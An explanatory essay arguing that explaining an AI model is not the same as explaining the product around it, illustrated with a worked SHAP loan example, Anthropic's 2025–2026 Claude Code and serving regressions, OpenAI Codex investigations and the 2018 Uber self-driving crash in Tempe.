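# Explaining AI products whose behavior depends on more than the model

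## What surrounds the model in an AI product

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the results of machine-learned software understandable to people. Most of its methods explain what a single trained model does, for instance by showing which inputs most affected an answer or which small change would have produced a different one. But people usually use a model as part of a product, such as a chatbot or a risk alert, in which ordinary software does many other jobs, and they then act on the product's output. A correct explanation of the model can therefore leave out the reason for what happened.

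A hypothetical loan application shows where the other reasons for a product's behavior can arise. Dana asks a bank's chatbot for a loan, and her request goes through six steps.

1. Software prepares the inputs. It takes Dana's income (30,000 euros) from the chat, and her debt (20,000) and missed payments (two) from a credit file. If the file belongs to another Dana, or the software fills a blank field with a default value, the result changes before the model has run at all.
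2. The model turns the three numbers into an estimated probability that Dana will not repay: 24%. A model trained on other loans would give another figure.
3. Software compares the score with a *threshold*, the cutoff at which a score triggers an action. This bank refuses above 20%. With a cutoff of 25%, Dana gets the loan.
4. A filter applies rules that disregard the score. This one refuses anyone with an open fraud alert; Dana has none.
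5. The interface shows a message that the bank cannot offer the loan. It could have shown a smaller loan, or a button for requesting a review, and Dana might then have ended up somewhere else.
6. People act. A loan officer may overturn the refusal, and Dana may appeal, pay off some debt or try another bank.

(A real chatbot would contain a second model to read and write the messages. Dividing responsibility along a chain of models is a harder problem.)

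The *model*, here step 2, is the trained part that turns an input into an output. The *wrapper* is everything else in the product: the preparation, the threshold, the filter and the interface. In products built on language models, which generate text, the wrapper also includes the standing instructions sent with the user's words, any memory, and the software that runs the model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) adds retrieval of outside documents, tools such as code interpreters, and guardrails to this list. Developers can update these parts without retraining the model, so a product's behavior can change while its model stays the same. The *workflow*, step 6, is the people and procedures that receive the output and act on it. The model, wrapper and workflow together make up the *system*.

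The textbook chapter *From Models to Systems* uses the engineer Geoff Hulten's example of a toaster whose model chooses the toasting time. Because any model will sometimes be wrong, the designer can add code that caps the time, a temperature sensor that stops the heating, and a thermal fuse. When the cap shortens the toasting, the toast comes out paler than the model's setting would have made it, and studying the model won't reveal why.

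The *wrapper problem* is the gap left when someone explains the model but leaves out the product's behavior or the right use of its output. The phrase is convenient but not an established term. Vendors already use similar words for something else. In *The LLM wrapper problem*, Solis uses them to mean a thin application built on another company's language model, with no approved source of answers behind it.

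### How feature attribution works

The most common model-level explanation in practice is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution. SHAP and LIME are the best-known versions. The calculation below follows SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players.

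The shares must add up to the difference between Dana's score and the score of a *baseline*, a reference case that stands in for knowing nothing about the applicant. Suppose the baseline is a customer with an income of 40,000, a debt of 10,000 and no missed payments, whom the model scores at 10%. Dana's score is 14 points higher, and the method divides those 14 points by running the model on every mixture of Dana's values and baseline values.

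| Inputs set to Dana's values (the rest at baseline) | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| income | 12% |
| debt | 13% |
| missed payments | 16% |
| income and debt | 15% |
| income and missed payments | 18% |
| debt and missed payments | 22% |
| all three | 24% |

Income adds 2 points wherever it comes in the order. Debt adds 3 points if missed payments are still at the baseline (10 to 13) but 6 if they are already set to Dana's value (16 to 22), because in this model debt and missed payments together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives debt 4.5 points, missed payments 7.5 and income 2. Three inputs require eight runs of the model, and each further input doubles that number. With 23 inputs it passes eight million, so practical versions run only a sample of the mixtures.

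Each factor's share of the score depends on the baseline as much as on Dana. If Dana is compared with a customer who also owes 20,000, the starting score is 13%, missed payments add 9 points, income adds 2 and debt adds nothing. The model, Dana's details and the final score of 24% stay the same.

The attribution shows how far each input moved Dana's score away from the reference case. It doesn't explain the 20% threshold, which came from the bank's prices. Suppose the bank earns 25 euros on every 100 it lends to someone who repays, and loses the whole 100 on someone who does not. It breaks even at a default probability of exactly 20%, since 0.8 × 25 equals 0.2 × 100. If higher interest raises the earnings to 34 euros, the break-even point rises above 25% and Dana's unchanged score is good enough.

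The shares also don't show which inputs mattered to the refusal, but the table does if we start from the applicant's actual values and reset one input at a time to its baseline. Resetting missed payments lowers the score to 15%, and resetting debt lowers it to 18%, so the bank lends in either case. With income reset, the score is still 22% and the bank refuses. Income therefore has a share of the score but, by itself, no effect on the decision. If the threshold were 17%, resetting debt alone would no longer be enough to get the loan, though the shares would be the same.

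Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue on these grounds that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. For decisions, they propose counterfactual explanations, each of which is a set of inputs that would change the decision if all of them were changed, but not if only some were. They add that this is not a criticism of attribution methods, which were designed for a different purpose.

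### Three questions a user may ask

Dana could be asking why the model gave 24%, why the product refused her, or what she should do now. The attribution helps answer the first question. Answering the second requires a *system-level explanation*, an account of how the components, and where relevant the people, together produced the result. In Dana's case, it would cover the inputs from the file, the score, the cutoff, and the fact that there was no fraud alert and no review by an officer. Answering the third requires *guidance for use*, which explains what an output means, when to rely on it and what to do next.

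A good answer to one of these questions may leave the others unanswered. If the two missed payments belong to somebody else, the attribution is still correct to give them 7.5 points, because the model did receive that number. But Dana needs to know that the entry came from a credit file and that she can dispute it. If the entry is right, resetting the missed payments would reverse the decision, but she can't undo them, so the useful advice is to pay off 10,000 euros of debt and apply again. She could follow that advice successfully and never learn that the missed payments had weighed more than the debt.

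People are poor at noticing what they can't learn from a chart. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. Four of the nine used the sign and size of a feature's SHAP share to predict how changing that feature would move the score. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". That does not follow, because a share measures the effect of a feature's current value relative to a baseline, not the effect of changing that value. Seeing three kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably help. Several interviewees picked a favorite and read the others as confirming it.

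In a subsequent online experiment with 316 participants, those who had only the SHAP chart and a short note on its meaning answered 67.6% of the questions the chart could settle. They recognized 28.7% of the questions it could not settle, where the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". A chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits and then supplied a more suitable explanation raised this to 65.7% in a later test without the chatbot, which still left about one in three unrecognized. The questions all concerned the model, such as what an applicant could change to reach a score of 50 or whether a feature mattered most for everyone. The experiment is therefore relevant to the gap between the first question and the third. It did not test whether people notice that a threshold or a filter is missing from the account, and there is little reason to expect them to do better when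 they have never heard of the missing part.

The third question seems to go unanswered fairly often outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) cites studies in which non-technical users of deployed products found the explanations of limited help in taking action, even when the underlying methods did well in algorithmic tests.

### What practitioners ran into

Developers faced the wrapper problem before today's chatbots existed. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), in fields including banking, healthcare, transport and social media. Seventeen described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The interviews averaged 52 minutes and covered when and why interpretability came up in the practitioners' work and who else it involved. The researchers then coded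 the transcripts for recurring themes.

While a team was building a model, the interviewees mostly talked about the model itself, such as odd cases, important features, and comparisons between versions. After deployment, they also talked about the software around it. One lead data scientist described a fault that appeared when the team integrated a model with the rest of the software. A colleague had said to reuse the old parameters, and it was unclear whether the model or the data engineering had caused the fault. "Figuring out which side has the problem" was grueling. Six interviewees said that tracing an unexpected result could require looking beyond any single model. Hong and colleagues concluded that interpretability challenges "may stem from problems with the whole software system". Among end users, bank representatives wanted explanations that would help them turn a declined loan into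 an accepted one, and physicians wanted to know what about a patient they could change.

The researchers wrote "may", and their study supports no stronger claim. They interviewed industry acquaintances and people those acquaintances suggested, all with some experience of the subject. The interviews therefore show that the problem occurs, but not how often. They also describe practice in 2020 or earlier.

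Two newer studies asked practitioners about explanation methods rather than the software around the model, so their figures are consistent with the older finding but don't test it. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people from industry and academia between December 2023 and September 2024, and 73% reported low satisfaction with current methods. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% had difficulty explaining results to end users and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into workflows, although about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful.

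Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that explaining each component separately does not explain a product that works through many steps. The explanations come in different units (a map of important pixels, weights on words, a log of actions), and an error at one step may not show up until several steps later. Attribution also does not carry over from inputs to components. One can replace Dana's debt with a typical debt and run the model again, but a product without its perception component may not run at all, so many of the mixtures in a table like the one above would have no meaningful score. The argument is based on how such products work and has not been tested by experiment, but the point about units is hard to refute.

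### How far an explanation should reach

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) go further and want explanations to cover the people involved as well. They point out that ordinary users cannot inspect the big commercial language models, which run on company servers, and would probably gain little if they could. Knowing what activates neuron 2142, for example, is unlikely to help a high-school student using ChatGPT for homework. They also observe that what people call an AI system is nearly always a "human-AI assemblage", which cannot be explained by describing the machine alone. They therefore define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question, whether the answer lies inside the model or outside it.

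Ehsan and Riedl give the example of Aziz, a software seller whose pricing tool recommends a price and displays the main features behind it. Aziz bids that price and the client walks out. The tool's chart may have been accurate, but Aziz didn't know that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, or that a director had sold at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Ehsan and Riedl propose attaching notes on who did what, when and why to the tool's output, which requires no access to the model. They report that in an earlier study with users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, such notes helped people judge how far to trust the tool. Official language was already nearly as broad in 2019, when, according to *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI took explainability to cover both the technical and the human processes behind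 a decision.

A definition this wide may not exclude anything. The feature chart, the colleagues' rejections, the pandemic and the age of the training data each answer some question about why Aziz lost the bid, and the definition gives no way to rank them or to show that one is wrong. Several works raise this general concern, though none responds directly to Ehsan and Riedl. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) found little agreement on what an "explanation" is. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) expresses doubt that explanation methods will ever formalize notions as broad as "trust" or "understanding". In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to define the problem formally before designing the method.

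The demand for precision is fair, but explanations limited to the model often fail to meet it too. Haufe and colleagues mainly criticize popular methods for explaining models, which they say systematically assign importance to inputs unrelated to the thing predicted. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation was meant to achieve.

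How someone will use the explanation is a better source of precision. The essay *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* suggests writing each use down as a decision problem, with a choice of action, an uncertain state of the world and a rule for scoring the outcome. This method can be applied to the whole product as well as to the model. For Aziz, one can compare the bids of sellers who have the colleagues' notes with the bids of sellers who have only the chart. For Dana, one can rerun the product with a corrected credit file or a different cutoff and see whether the refusal stands. The bank can also check whether applicants who follow its advice get their loans.

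## A coding assistant that got worse through changes around the model

To rerun a product with one part changed, a person has to know what its parts are and when each last changed. Most users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, did not know this in the spring of 2026. Claude Code is an *agent*, a product in which a language model works through a task in many steps, here by reading files, editing them and running commands. The software around the model, which engineers call the *harness* and many researchers call the "scaffold", gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and runs its steps in a loop.

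During March and April, users complained that Claude Code had become hasty and forgetful. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes around the model. The changes did not affect developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (the API).

### The three changes

The first change was to reasoning effort. Claude writes out reasoning before it answers or acts, and more reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer and uses up more of a subscriber's allowance. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the Opus 4.6 model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code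 felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on the default. The company now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make idle sessions quicker to resume, but a bug kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning for the rest of the session. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

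The last change added a line to Claude Code's *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to the model. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. From April 16, the line instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Engineers later tested the prompt with individual lines removed, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The company did not name the evaluation or give the results of the others, so it is hard to judge from the 3% drop how much users' work suffered.

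### How the caching bug worked

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time, including files, tool results and the model's earlier reasoning. To save time and money, Anthropic's servers keep the processed conversation in a temporary store, the *cache*, and reuse it if the next request starts with the same text. The bug arose from an attempt to save a little more time and money.

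1. A developer leaves a session alone for over an hour. By then the server has deleted the cached conversation to make room for others.
2. The developer comes back. The server has to process everything again anyway, so this is a cheap moment to shorten the conversation. The harness tells the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning and drop the older ones.
3. On the next turn, the harness should have gone back to sending the full reasoning. Instead the instruction stayed on, and every later request dropped all but the latest block.
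4. If the developer sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the harness treated it as a new turn. The model then lost even the reasoning behind the step it was on.
5. Each deletion also changed the text, which no longer matched the cache, so the server had to process it again. Anthropic believes that this is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

The harness kept the model's edits and commands in the conversation but dropped the reasoning behind them. A model-level explanation would have helped little, because feature attribution cannot attribute any of the output to reasoning that was missing from the input.

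### One session on April 1

Suppose a developer, Ines, spends the morning of April 1 fixing how her company's software rounds invoices. She subscribes to the Max plan and has never changed the effort setting, so it is on medium. Claude works out that one odd-looking function must stay as it is because an old contract depends on it, and edits a different file. Ines then goes to lunch and a long meeting.

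When Ines resumes the session, the harness drops Claude's reasoning from that morning. Claude can see which file it edited but not why it left the odd function alone, so it proposes to "clean up" that function. Ines objects, but two turns later Claude proposes a similar change to a related function because it has lost the reasoning it wrote in response. It also edits one file without reading the tests, though it might have read them at a high effort setting. Her allowance is shrinking faster than usual.

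She tries the obvious remedies. Starting a fresh session stops the forgetting, but the model still works at medium effort. Raising the effort in the old session produces longer reasoning, but the harness then throws most of it away. She would need to do both to get back to what she had in February. Because the model's answers also vary from run to run, she can learn very little from trying each remedy once.

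The version history would have misled her. In Anthropic's *Changelog*, the entries for April 1 include two fixes for caching problems in long or resumed sessions and a change that turned off summaries of the model's reasoning by default. Any of these might look like the cause. The entries for March 26 include a new message suggesting that people who return after 75 minutes clear the conversation, but they don't mention deleting reasoning.

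(Ines is unlucky as well as hypothetical. Anthropic says that an unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so hers has to be one of the others.)

### Why the checks missed the faults

Anthropic's tests detected a small loss of quality at lower effort. The company wrongly judged that the added speed was worth it.

The caching bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests are likely to include. Many staff were also using a build of Claude Code for trying out new features instead of the public one. When engineers tried to reproduce the bug, the display change and an internal experiment with message queues made this harder. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards they had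 Anthropic's automated reviewer check the faulty code again and supplied the other relevant code repositories. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but the developer Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he did more of his prompting in idle sessions than in new ones. One heavy user can't show how common this is, but if many developers work like him, the checks left out an ordinary way of using the product.

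The length limits went through several weeks of internal testing without a visible loss, because the set of evaluations was too narrow.

All of this was harder to see because the faults overlapped. The table shows which faults could have affected two customers who stayed on Opus 4.6 and never changed the effort setting. The caching bug is listed wherever it could have affected a resumed session.

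| Dates in 2026 | Team customer | Max subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | medium effort | medium effort |
| March 26–April 6 | medium effort, caching bug | medium effort, caching bug |
| April 7–9 | caching bug | medium effort, caching bug |
| April 10–15 | none | medium effort |
| April 16–19 | length limits | medium effort, length limits |
| April 20–21 | none | medium effort |

The columns differ because the April 7 reversal did not reach everyone. According to the changelog, the default rose that day for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid through the API or a cloud platform, but not until April 22 for Pro and Max subscribers on the older models. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) confirms the April 22 change. Anthropic's report gives only the April 7 date and dates the end of all three problems to April 20.

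Two colleagues discussing the assistant on April 12 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions and both been right. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and the combined effect of the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

In the week of April 16, Anthropic (2026) also made Opus 4.7 the default on the Max plan, with a new, higher effort level. A Max subscriber who accepted the defaults got a different model, effort level and prompt together, so nobody can attribute what that person noticed afterwards to the harness alone. The test with the prompt line removed is better evidence of that line's effect, because it held the model fixed and the drop also appeared with the older model. It does not show how Opus 4.7 compared with its predecessor in daily use.

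### What the session logs could establish

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at AMD, and her collaborator Ben Vanik, who according to VibeCodeHQ had been running more than 50 Claude Code sessions at once. They had Claude analyze their logs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1.

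The clearest measure is the number of files the model read per edit. This ratio was 6.6 up to February 12, 2.8 from then to March 7, and 2.0 from March 8 to 23. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These counts of recorded actions fit the complaint that Claude had begun to edit files before reading them.

The dates fit Anthropic's account much less well. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. In a reply to the audit, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, wrote that Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason when Opus 4.6 launched on February 9. The audit's "good" period therefore includes a change of model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms in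 the audit align closely with Anthropic's three causes. That seems right about the symptoms, but most of the fall in the reading ratio must have come from something else.

The team's work had also changed. They ran one to three sessions at a time in February and ten or more in March, across more projects, and different tasks require different amounts of reading. The baseline is also small. The audit's percentages imply roughly 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one, and Claude had deleted most of the January logs. The team also built a script to catch phrases such as "good stopping point", which was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But they wrote the script in response to those phrases, so it may not have been running before then.

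The audit's main claim linked the decline to the weeks in early March when Claude Code stopped storing readable reasoning in the logs. Cherny replied that this changed only the display, not the reasoning itself. The audit already contained a partial answer. It estimated the length of hidden reasoning from an attached code, whose length had a 0.97 correlation with that of the visible text. By that estimate, reasoning had shrunk by about two thirds before the hiding began. However, McCanna found that the readable text on a user's machine had only ever been a summary of the model's reasoning. Users could count Claude's actions, but they could not check how much it had reasoned or what the harness had deleted.

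Other outside figures are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites a security executive whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality, with no breakdown by cause. She also cites tests by the firm Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, only slightly more than the 51% and 50% for two older Claude models.

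That leaves Anthropic's own account as the only evidence for the causes. It is specific about dates and versions and includes details that embarrass the company, which makes it more credible. It does not give the number of sessions affected by the caching bug, and it can't establish the motive for the changes. Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but it maintains that it never degrades its models on purpose. Lower effort and shorter conversations save computing power whatever the motive, so the technical record is consistent with both explanations.

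### Faults in the software that runs the model

Anthropic had similar problems the year before. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults from August and September 2025, all in the software that serves the model to users.

One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It began on August 5, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can affect many users, because each sends many messages. At 0.8% per message, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice, the errors were more concentrated among particular users, because someone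 whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there for the follow-ups.

Another fault, a wrong setting on some servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It lasted from August 25 to September 2.

The third fault was in how the software selects *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that make up the text. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The serving software keeps the most likely candidates and picks one at random, according to those probabilities. Anthropic spreads each model over many chips, which have to coordinate to find the most likely candidates. The chips did part of this arithmetic at 16-bit precision and part at 32-bit, so they could get different results for which token ranked first, and the best candidate was sometimes dropped. In December 2024, engineers put in a workaround for one case of this. In late August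 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

If the model gives "return" a 90% probability as the next word in a program but the software drops that candidate, the user gets one of the words that share the remaining 10%. An accurate explanation of why the model favored "return" would then be about a word the user never saw. The bug was hard to trace because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in one model, Haiku 3.5, suspected it in two others, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

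Anthropic's tests had missed these faults too, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the live product. Those measures did not prevent the 2026 problems, though the later faults were in a different layer of the product.

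### When there is no single cause

OpenAI also received a wave of complaints about Codex, its rival coding agent, around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025. A team spent a week working only on these complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug in token selection made answers switch language mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. Codex also shortens long conversations by having the model summarize them and start again from the summary. Results got worse with each summary, and a growing share of sessions used this feature.

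The team also ruled out possible causes, and Anthropic's reports contain less of this. They tested two months of prompt changes and found no harm. They compared the exact text reaching the model across months of versions and found two extra line breaks, which made no difference. To reduce the number of possible causes, they removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and moved all staff onto the setup customers had.

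Even so, they missed a severe slowdown that Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced to a security measure in the public versions of Codex from October 1. When Codex started, it deleted certain settings that tell programs where to find shared code libraries. This had no effect on most machines, but on some set up for scientific computing, programs that Codex launched could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries and silently fell back on slow ones. Fitch measured 2.71 seconds for a calculation that should have taken 0.24, and he gives a slowdown of 100 to 300 times for some work on graphics chips. He reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

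Fitch has a stake in the story, but OpenAI confirmed the cause in its release notes, credited him, and reported a slowdown of ten times or more. Engineers wrote in the note attached to OpenAI's fix that they had added the measure as a precaution, without a known threat in mind. Fitch says the deletion ran before any diagnostic tool had loaded, so the investigators' tools could not have shown it.

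This fault does not overturn OpenAI's conclusion. It slowed tools without making the model's answers worse, affected particular machines, and appeared two weeks after the launch that prompted the complaints. But it may have had indirect effects. Tibo's team had noticed the model retrying tasks with increasingly long time limits and attributed this to the model's persistence. A program running at a tenth of its normal speed would produce the same pattern, although neither Tibo nor Fitch makes this connection.

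### What a useful record would contain

Nolan reports that when complaints about Claude Code grew, Anthropic first responded that it had announced the relevant changes in its public changelog. This was true of the effort setting, whose new default appeared in the March 4 release notes and in a dialog inside the product. But one user who replied to Cherny had not noticed the change until the quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day of work. A one-time notice is easy to click away, and a setting that matters this much should be visible while people work. Anthropic moved in that direction in late April and May, when it made the current effort level available to usage logs, the on-screen status line and users' own scripts.

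Anthropic gave no notice of the other two changes. The changelog has no entry for the deletion of old reasoning, its repair on April 10 or the length limits of April 16, and the April 20 release notes don't mention the removal of those limits. Anthropic couldn't have announced a bug it didn't know about, but it did know that it meant to delete old reasoning after an idle hour. If it had said so in even one sentence, Ines would have known to try the same request in a resumed session and in a fresh one.

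Each session would have needed its own record of the version, the model, the effort level, the active feature flags, the system prompt edition, and anything the harness removed from the conversation. A list of versions would not have been enough, because two people on the same version can have different models, effort levels and feature flags. With session records, Laurenzo and Vanik could have sorted their sessions by these conditions instead of by date. They would still have needed to compare similar tasks, as controlled comparisons of harnesses do.

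Outsiders supply some of the missing information. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.190* (2026) records reworded system prompts and new internal flags in a June release. Anthropic's entries have also become more informative. On October 30, 2026, it announced that Claude Code would summarize long conversations left idle in two more of its apps. On November 4, it warned that resuming a conversation begun on an older version could now drop the model's earlier reasoning. Two days later, it added a setting that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, so that each flag keeps its built-in value. A developer who suspects a hidden change can use this setting to at least keep the flags constant while testing.

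## The 2018 self-driving crash in Tempe and blame among components

Claude Code's users had no step-by-step record of what the software around the model was doing, but such a record exists for a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

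The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning fault, used the car's data and video to build the timeline in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

The car sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labeled each object (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other"), predicted where it would go, and planned the car's movements accordingly. The table shows the software's output for the woman. The first label came from radar data, and all the later ones came from lidar data.

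| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
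| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and started the prediction over, as if the object were new. The woman was crossing the road, so the software kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, its goal was wrong because the software expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. Objects labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

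At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than the software's limits allowed. The main limit was 7 meters per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity (g).

In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second. Uber called this delay *action suppression* and had added it because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision,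 so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car had already slowed to 40.5 mph, but only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's setup switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands.

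The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. She turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### Did the classifier fail?

The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but its *classifier*, the part that assigns labels, never labeled her a pedestrian. That failure is the obvious explanation for the crash, and early accounts also looked for a single faulty part. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (2019), published before the final accident report, attributes the crash to a false positive in detecting the pedestrian and suggests adjusting the sensitivity. The car's detection and tracking data don't fit that account well.

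The wrong labels also leave much of the crash unexplained. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had identified the pedestrian as a bicycle directly in the car's path, which was reason enough to brake. A feature attribution might show which laser reflections made her look like a bicycle, but not that the software had erased the record of her earlier movements or was about to wait a second before braking. The NTSB thought any developer of such a system should expect mislabeling, and it criticized Uber for not adding safeguards to manage the risk.

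A better classifier might have saved her even if everything else had stayed the same. The software did not treat crossing mid-block as a goal that pedestrians might have, but according to the NTSB, it could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement as long as it kept detecting that person as a pedestrian. The classifier would therefore have had to label her correctly early on and keep that label. If it had switched between the correct label and others, the software would still have discarded the history of her movement.

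### Changing one part at a time

For the other parts, the evidence ranges from physical tests to plain inference. If the software had kept her past positions when the label changed, it might have picked up the sideways movement. That is a guess, and the software would still have treated her as stationary whenever the label was "other". Adding mid-block crossing to the possible goals of pedestrians would probably have changed nothing by itself, because the software never applied the pedestrian label to her. (Uber knew about jaywalkers. It trained its operators to watch for them, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.)

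Uber later changed both the history rule and the goals, then reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version correctly labeled the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Even if Uber's simulation of its own fix is accurate, it shows only that the new version as a whole was good enough, not which changes were necessary.

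The braking rules are easier to separate, because the recorded speeds allow a rough calculation that the investigators did not publish. When the one-second delay began, the car was going 43.2 mph (19.3 meters per second) and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or 9.0 meters per second squared. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, here 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9.0) = 20.7 meters, or 68 feet. The car could therefore have stopped in time, but only by braking fully and at once.

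Uber's software had both the delay and the limits on braking. Braking was capped at 7 meters per second squared and could increase by only 5 meters per second squared each second, so reaching the cap from zero took 1.4 seconds. The table gives the estimated outcome with each obstacle in place or removed, assuming that the repaired software brakes even when it can't avoid a collision.

| | Uber's braking limits | Full braking |
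|---|---|---|
| One-second delay | hits her at 39 mph (as happened) | hits her at about 36 mph |
| No delay | hits her at a little over 30 mph | stops about 5 feet short |

An engineer who tests each repair separately would reject both, because the car still hits the pedestrian unless both are made. If the engineer instead starts with the fully repaired car, putting either fault back causes the crash, so each fault seems to deserve all the blame. The averaging rule behind SHAP would give each repair half the credit, which is fair but hides that either repair alone achieves almost nothing.

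The margin in the last cell is small. If the brakes took a fifth of a second to respond, the car would hit her at 10 to 15 mph. People more often survive slower collisions, so removing the delay alone might have saved her life without preventing the crash, but the figures aren't enough to say it probably would have.

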